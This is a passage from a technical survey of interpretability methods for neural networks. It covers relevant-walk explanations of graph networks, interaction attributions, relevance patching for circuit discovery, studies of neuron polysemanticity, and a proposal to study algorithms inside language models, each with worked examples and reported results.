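*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) deals with longer combinations. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the words of a sentence and their grammatical links. In each layer of a graph neural network, every node receives information from its neighbors and from itself, so information from one node can reach the output by many routes. A walk is one such route, defined by the node it passes through at each layer.

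Their method, GNN-LRP, starts at the output and applies LRP one layer at a time, but keeps the relevance of each route separate. If every node held a single number, the score of a walk from I through J to K would be

R(I→J→K) = R(K) · s(J|K) · s(I|J)

where R(K) is the relevance of node K in the top layer and s(J|K) is the fraction of K's relevance that LRP passes down to J. Real nodes hold several numbers, so GNN-LRP tracks the relevance of each.

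In a constructed network with two nodes, A and B, one graph layer and an output of 10, LRP gives 6 to A and 4 to B in the top layer. A's 6 comes from A (4) and B (2) in the layer below, and B's 4 comes from A (1) and B (3). The four walks therefore score 4, 2, 1 and 3, which add up to the output of 10. Walk scores also add up to the output in deeper networks, as long as LRP conserves relevance.

Adding up the walks that start at each node gives the ordinary heatmap, here 5 for A and 5 for B. A network whose nodes each contributed 5 without ever exchanging information would have the same heatmap.

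Schnake and colleagues found several cases where the route through the network mattered. VGG-16 sometimes recognizes a dumbbell partly by the arm that holds it. They treated the image as a grid of connected nodes and showed that earlier layers detected the arm and the dumbbell separately, and a later block combined them. They also found that a network for film reviews misread a sarcastic sentence because the walks were too short to connect the words that made it sarcastic, and phrases such as "more entertained" dominated instead.

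The difficulty is the number of walks. If every node connects to every other, M nodes and L layers give Mᴸ⁺¹ walks, because a walk can pass through any of the M nodes at each of its L + 1 positions. Twenty words give 8,000 walks with two layers and about 80 million billion with twelve. Sparse graphs have fewer walks, but each additional layer still multiplies the number.

### The case for simple heatmaps

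Heatmaps take much less computation than BiLRP. For embeddings of 768 numbers, BiLRP needs 1,536 backward passes, which took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes per sentence pair on an older graphics card. The LRP scores for a sentence can be reused, since they don't depend on which sentence it is compared with. Eberle and colleagues also reduced the computation for VGG-16 by projecting its features down to 100 dimensions.

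*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) scores a group of nodes without listing the walks inside it. The algorithm passes relevance down one layer at a time, keeping only what reaches the group and adding it up before moving on. With 20 words, twelve layers and one number per node, this takes at most about 4,800 multiplications. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar procedure to find the highest-scoring walks. Its search is exact for walks through single neurons but approximate for walks through whole nodes.

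Heatmaps may also capture most of what matters. Schnake and colleagues ran an activation test on graphs, adding nodes instead of words. For film reviews, walks scored 20.05, node scores from LRP 19.58 and a random order 15.27. Node scores achieved about 90% of the walks' improvement over a random order, but only 60% on one synthetic task. Adding one node at a time probably understates the value of walks, as Schnake and colleagues point out, because some nodes matter only together.

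Explanations that include interactions are also hard to read. A BiLRP explanation of two images with d features each has d × d scores, which *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) represents as a web of weighted links between the images. Showing only the strongest links, or summing them by part of speech as Vasileiou and Eberle did, discards some of the detail that justified the extra work. For language models, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses information about interactions to compute its scores but gives only one score per token, so the reader can't see which tokens interacted.

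A deeper objection is that researchers don't agree on what an interaction is. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, compare several definitions on the function x₁ + x₁x₂². If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 3, the output is 10, and three of these definitions divide it as follows:

| Definition | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | x₁ and x₂ together |
|---|---|---|---|
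| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Serial Shapley value | 3.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Every row adds up to 10, so conservation doesn't determine which one to choose. The last row seems the most sensible, because x₂ has no effect when x₁ is 0. Similarity models are easier if the embedding is a linear function of the input, because multiplying out the dot product gives exactly one term for each pair of features. With a nonlinear network, there is again more than one way to divide the score. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes an alternative to BiLRP that also multiplies two sets of feature contributions, but computes them by integrating over interpolated inputs instead of using propagation rules.

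Baniecki and colleagues propose their own definition of interaction and apply it to Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google. They hide different sets of tokens in a prompt, recompute the AttnLRP scores each time, and measure how much the presence of one token changes another's score. One prompt asked whether a recipe with honey butter was suitable for a vegan. The single-token scores ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, while the interaction scores picked out "honey" with "butter", which is closer to the point of the question. In another prompt, one of the top pairs was "class" with "ify", the two halves of one word.

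Across 21 prompts, the interaction scores recovered more of the pairs people had marked as belonging together than the single-token scores did. This comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Baniecki and colleagues call this part of their work a qualitative showcase and acknowledge that interactions take more computation and are harder to understand.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, handle the large number of walks by pooling them into scores for sets of neurons. The score for a set of neurons in one layer and another set in a later layer is the total relevance of all walks that pass through both. Eberle is not an author of this paper, but four of its five authors also worked on GNN-LRP.

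To test these scores, Xiong and colleagues removed each set of neurons separately and then both together. If A and B are the two sets and f is the output, their measure of the interaction is

f − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without A and B)

This measure is zero when the effects of A and B add up. In a small network for handwritten digits, the pooled walk scores had a correlation of 0.95 with it, compared with 0.46 for sums of ordinary LRP scores. The correlations were 0.53 and almost zero for individual channels of VGG-16, but closer together, at 0.40 and 0.33, for larger clusters of its neurons. Pooling walks therefore seems to preserve information about interactions, at least in image networks. Xiong and colleagues did not test language models. They suggest that a variant of their score could divide a model's output among circuits, small sets of connected components that together carry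 out a behavior, but leave this to future work.

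## From explaining inputs to finding circuits and algorithms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the parts of a model that produce a behavior and try to work out what those parts do. Attribution can help find them, because a backward pass from the output to the input words goes through every component in between. Eberle co-authored a method that uses the backward pass this way, but has also argued that a list of important components does not explain how a model solves a problem.

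### Patching and two shortcuts

The standard test of an internal component is activation patching, which resembles an input perturbation test inside the model. The experimenter picks two prompts that call for different answers, runs the model on the first, and overwrites one component's activation with its value from the second. The effect of component n is the resulting change in behavior, averaged over many prompt pairs:

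c(n) = E[ L(first prompt, with n set to n′) − L(first prompt) ]

Here n′ is the component's activation on the second prompt, and L is a measure of behavior, such as the difference between the model's scores for two possible answers.

Every component needs its own run, so testing 10,000 neurons takes 10,000 runs per prompt pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient:

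c(n) ≈ E[ (n′ − n)ᵀ ∂L/∂n ]

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. It is Gradient×Input with the change in activation in place of the activation itself, so it has similar weaknesses.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, with Eberle as second author, therefore replaced the gradient. In LRP, a component's relevance is its activation times a propagation coefficient ρ, which combines the effects of all the sharing rules between that component and the output. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), uses this coefficient instead:

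c(n) ≈ E[ (n′ − n)ᵀ ρ ]

In the earlier LayerNorm example, the input (1, 3) gave an output of 1, and both gradients were zero. Patching in (3, 1) lowers the output to −1, a change of −2. Attribution patching multiplies the changes in the two entries, 2 and −2, by zero and predicts no change. With the standard deviation frozen at 1, the coefficients are −0.5 and 0.5, so RelP predicts 2 × (−0.5) + (−2) × 0.5 = −2, which matches the actual change.

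RelP is exact here because (3, 1) happens to have the same standard deviation as (1, 3). If the patch is (3, 2), the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the output is again −1, so the true change is still −2. RelP predicts −1.5 because it keeps dividing by the old standard deviation. RelP is still a straight-line approximation of a curved function, though a better one than the gradient here.

### How well RelP predicts the effect of patching

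Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on indirect object identification, a standard task in this field. A typical prompt would be "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Tom". They built 100 pairs of prompts, with the roles of the two names swapped in the second prompt of each pair, and ran eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they correlated each shortcut's estimates with the results of real activation patching.

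They did this at three kinds of location. Attention outputs are what the attention heads produce. MLP outputs come from the blocks that sit between attention layers and process each token separately. The residual stream is the running sum of these outputs, which each layer reads from and adds to. Each cell in the table gives the correlation for attribution patching first, then for RelP.

| Location | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
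|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753 / 0.968 | 0.740 / 0.853 | 0.391 / 0.769 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.395 / 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.471 / 0.622 |

Across eight models, RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of 24 comparisons, with the one exception being attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching was useless, while RelP closely approximated activation patching. The gains on attention outputs were mostly small because attribution patching already did well there.

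The weakest RelP results came from Qwen2-7B, the largest model. One model can't establish a trend, but people mostly want a shortcut for large models, where real patching takes the most compute. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the predicted effects have the right size. If RelP underestimated every effect by a quarter, as in the (3, 2) example, the correlation would still be perfect.

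The paper lists the rule that freezes attention weights, but the experiments did not use it. The improvement therefore came from the rules for LayerNorm, activation functions and, in Qwen2 and Gemma2, multiplicative gates. Without the attention rule, the scores did not fully conserve relevance in the attention heads.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The units of these circuits were features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they set everything outside it to its average activation and computed

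(L(circuit) − L(nothing)) / (L(full model) − L(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference.

About 100 features accounted for most of the behavior, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over several points between the two activations. RelP needed one backward pass, whereas Integrated Gradients used ten steps.

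Unlike attribution patching, RelP needs a suitable set of rules for each architecture. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that they used small and medium-sized models, tasks with one-token answers, and prompt pairs that someone had to design in advance.

The need for prompt pairs now looks like less of a limitation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, developed the same method at about the same time and adopted the name RelP. They also tried it without a second prompt, measuring each neuron's activation from zero, which makes the RelP score equal to the neuron's LRP relevance. RelP still found smaller and more faithful circuits than Integrated Gradients.

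With paired prompts, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement, matching sparse autoencoder features. This was partly because Arora and colleagues measured neuron activations inside the MLP block, which expands each token's vector into many activations and then compresses them again. Earlier comparisons had used the compressed output, in which each number mixes many neurons. Measuring before the compression made the circuits about 100 times smaller, which may explain much of the gap between neurons and features in the Pythia experiment.

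Their benchmark results are less favorable to RelP. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks by how far their behavior is from the full model's, so lower is better. On Llama 3.1, RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks, the same as a plain version of attribution patching applied to the connections between components, although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing method on this benchmark. A randomly chosen circuit scored 0.74. RelP's advantage therefore seems to depend on the model and on how finely one divides it.

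### How many things does a neuron do?

Finding 200 important neurons helps only if someone can say what each one does. Many researchers have doubted that this is possible because neurons often seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Automated methods usually give each neuron only one description. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), with Eberle as last author, give each neuron five descriptions.

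PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model describe what the texts in each cluster share. If the five descriptions are similar, the neuron probably responds to one concept. OpenAI's single-description method had labeled one neuron in GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's descriptions of the same neuron included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

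To check the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues generated new texts to fit each one and compared the neuron's activations on these and on control texts. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's method. But the average over all five was only 0.65, and picking the best of five raises the score in itself, since the best of five still scored 0.65 when Kopf and colleagues gave neurons other neurons' descriptions.

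PRISM finds a good description for many neurons, but the scores are weak evidence that a typical neuron responds to five distinct concepts. If it did, texts for all five descriptions should activate it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score over all five descriptions was 0.52, barely above chance. Kopf and colleagues also found a high correlation between the polysemanticity scores and human judgment, but the judge was a co-author who rated six cases.

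In late 2026 several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

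Much of the disagreement with PRISM could come from that last choice. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", and sees these as extensions of a single function. A method that clusters texts by meaning would probably separate texts with the spelling fragments from texts about home repair and report the neuron as polysemantic.

The result also depends on whether one studies what activates a neuron or what the neuron adds to the model's computation. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied the latter in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model toward "John" both in a question about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and in one about the Gospels, for the evangelist. The neuron looks polysemantic if one considers only the texts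 that activate it. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't contradict PRISM, which describes only the texts that activate a neuron positively.

Even if most neurons are readable, a model's computation may still involve too many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Arora and colleagues' figure of 200 neurons is compatible with this, since choosing between "is" and "are" takes much less computation than predicting text in general. The post does not test the 90% estimate.

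### From components to algorithms

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that studying isolated mechanisms will not be enough to understand what a model does. They define an algorithm as a finite set of operations that turns an input into an output. They want researchers to identify algorithmic primitives, such as copying a token or detecting a duplicate, and then work out how models combine them. They compare primitives to a vocabulary and their composition to a grammar. For a chess program, the equivalent would be learning whether it searches ahead or recalls similar positions, which a map of its active components might not show.

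Eberle and colleagues propose a research program, AlgEval, that starts from hypotheses. Researchers choose a task with known solution methods, work out what each method would look like inside the model, and then check the model's activity against these predictions. They contrast this with circuit analysis that begins without a hypothesis, citing the view that nobody can interpret data with an "innocent eye", so it is better to state expectations openly.

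*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a statistical reason to agree. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) write that several interpretability methods, including feature attribution and sparse autoencoders, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses.

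Eberle and colleagues tested their approach on Llama-3.1, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The prompt described rooms connected in a small tree, two steps deep, and asked the model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a path led from the lobby to a goal room. Two textbook algorithms could solve this. Breadth-first search visits every room one step away before going further, while depth-first search follows one branch to its end and then backs up. The working assumption was that each layer might carry out one step of the search.

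In the 8B model, the final token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of 32 layers, and more to the incorrect path in only three. Attention to the goal room peaked in layers 13 and 14. To compare the model with breadth-first and depth-first search, Eberle and colleagues found the pair of rooms with the most similar internal representations in each layer and treated the resulting sequence as the model's search. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search, even though matching steps did not have to be in adjacent layers. The 70B model did not match either algorithm closely. The researchers conclude that the models don't search exhaustively and instead seem to shift attention gradually along the path to the goal.

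The negative result depends on the assumption about layers. A transformer can process all the rooms in parallel, so it could complete several steps of a breadth-first search in one layer, and the most similar pair of rooms would not show this. Applying the same analysis to a transformer trained to carry out breadth-first search would show whether the method can detect the algorithm.

The positive result relies on attention weights. Elsewhere in the paper, Eberle and colleagues note that attention has limits as a faithful explanation and recommend attribution methods to address them, including the 2022 rules. An attention weight shows how much one position draws on another, but not whether that information affects the answer. Almost any process that finds the right path might also attend to the rooms on it. A stronger test would be activation patching, which would replace the representation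 of a room on the correct path to see whether the answer changes. RelP could first narrow down which layers to try. AlgEval calls for such interventions, but the case study's conclusions rest on attention and similarity.

### Looking without a hypothesis, and with AI

The graph study also shows why some researchers prefer to start without a hypothesis, because a model may use a method that nobody has thought of. Neither of the two textbook candidates fit, and Eberle and colleagues arrived at their account by looking at the attention patterns. Their approach allows for this, since they want to combine hypotheses with bottom-up evidence and accept primitives that researchers find by observation.

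Arora and colleagues also give a practical reason. For many interesting behaviors, researchers don't know enough to design the paired prompts that patching needs. They traced a model's answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with high scores. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, produced capitals of other states. The groups matched those in earlier work on a different model, so the tracing was not entirely free of expectations, but the interventions could still have failed.

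Eberle and colleagues are more skeptical of using AI to explain AI. They accept that it has produced interesting results, but say that designing rigorous tests of algorithms probably requires reasoning skills that current models lack. Eberle's own work already uses AI for simpler tasks, such as writing PRISM's descriptions with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Kopf and colleagues caution that such descriptions may miss algorithmic operations that are hard to put into words.

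AI agents have since taken over more of the experimental work. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Another model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though it only had to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, which is fairly easy. More impressively, the descriptions could be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were badly wrong. This is good evidence that AI can test hypotheses about single neurons, but describing a neuron is still much easier than identifying an algorithm that thousands of them carry out.

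The position paper's wider claims about AI have held up less well. It presents algorithmic understanding as an alternative to scaling, which it says has diminishing returns, and it stresses that language models do poorly at multi-step planning. Models have improved quickly since then and now handle far longer chains of reasoning than a two-step tree requires. The returns from added computing power may still be diminishing, but this progress weakens the suggestion that the field needs a different way to improve performance.

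The case study can show only a limited amount about newer models, because Llama-3.1 had to answer in one word and so had to do any search inside a single pass through the network. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, and Eberle and colleagues anticipated that these models might move the search into the text. They suggest that written steps may be easier to analyze than internal activity, but warn that the steps may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.
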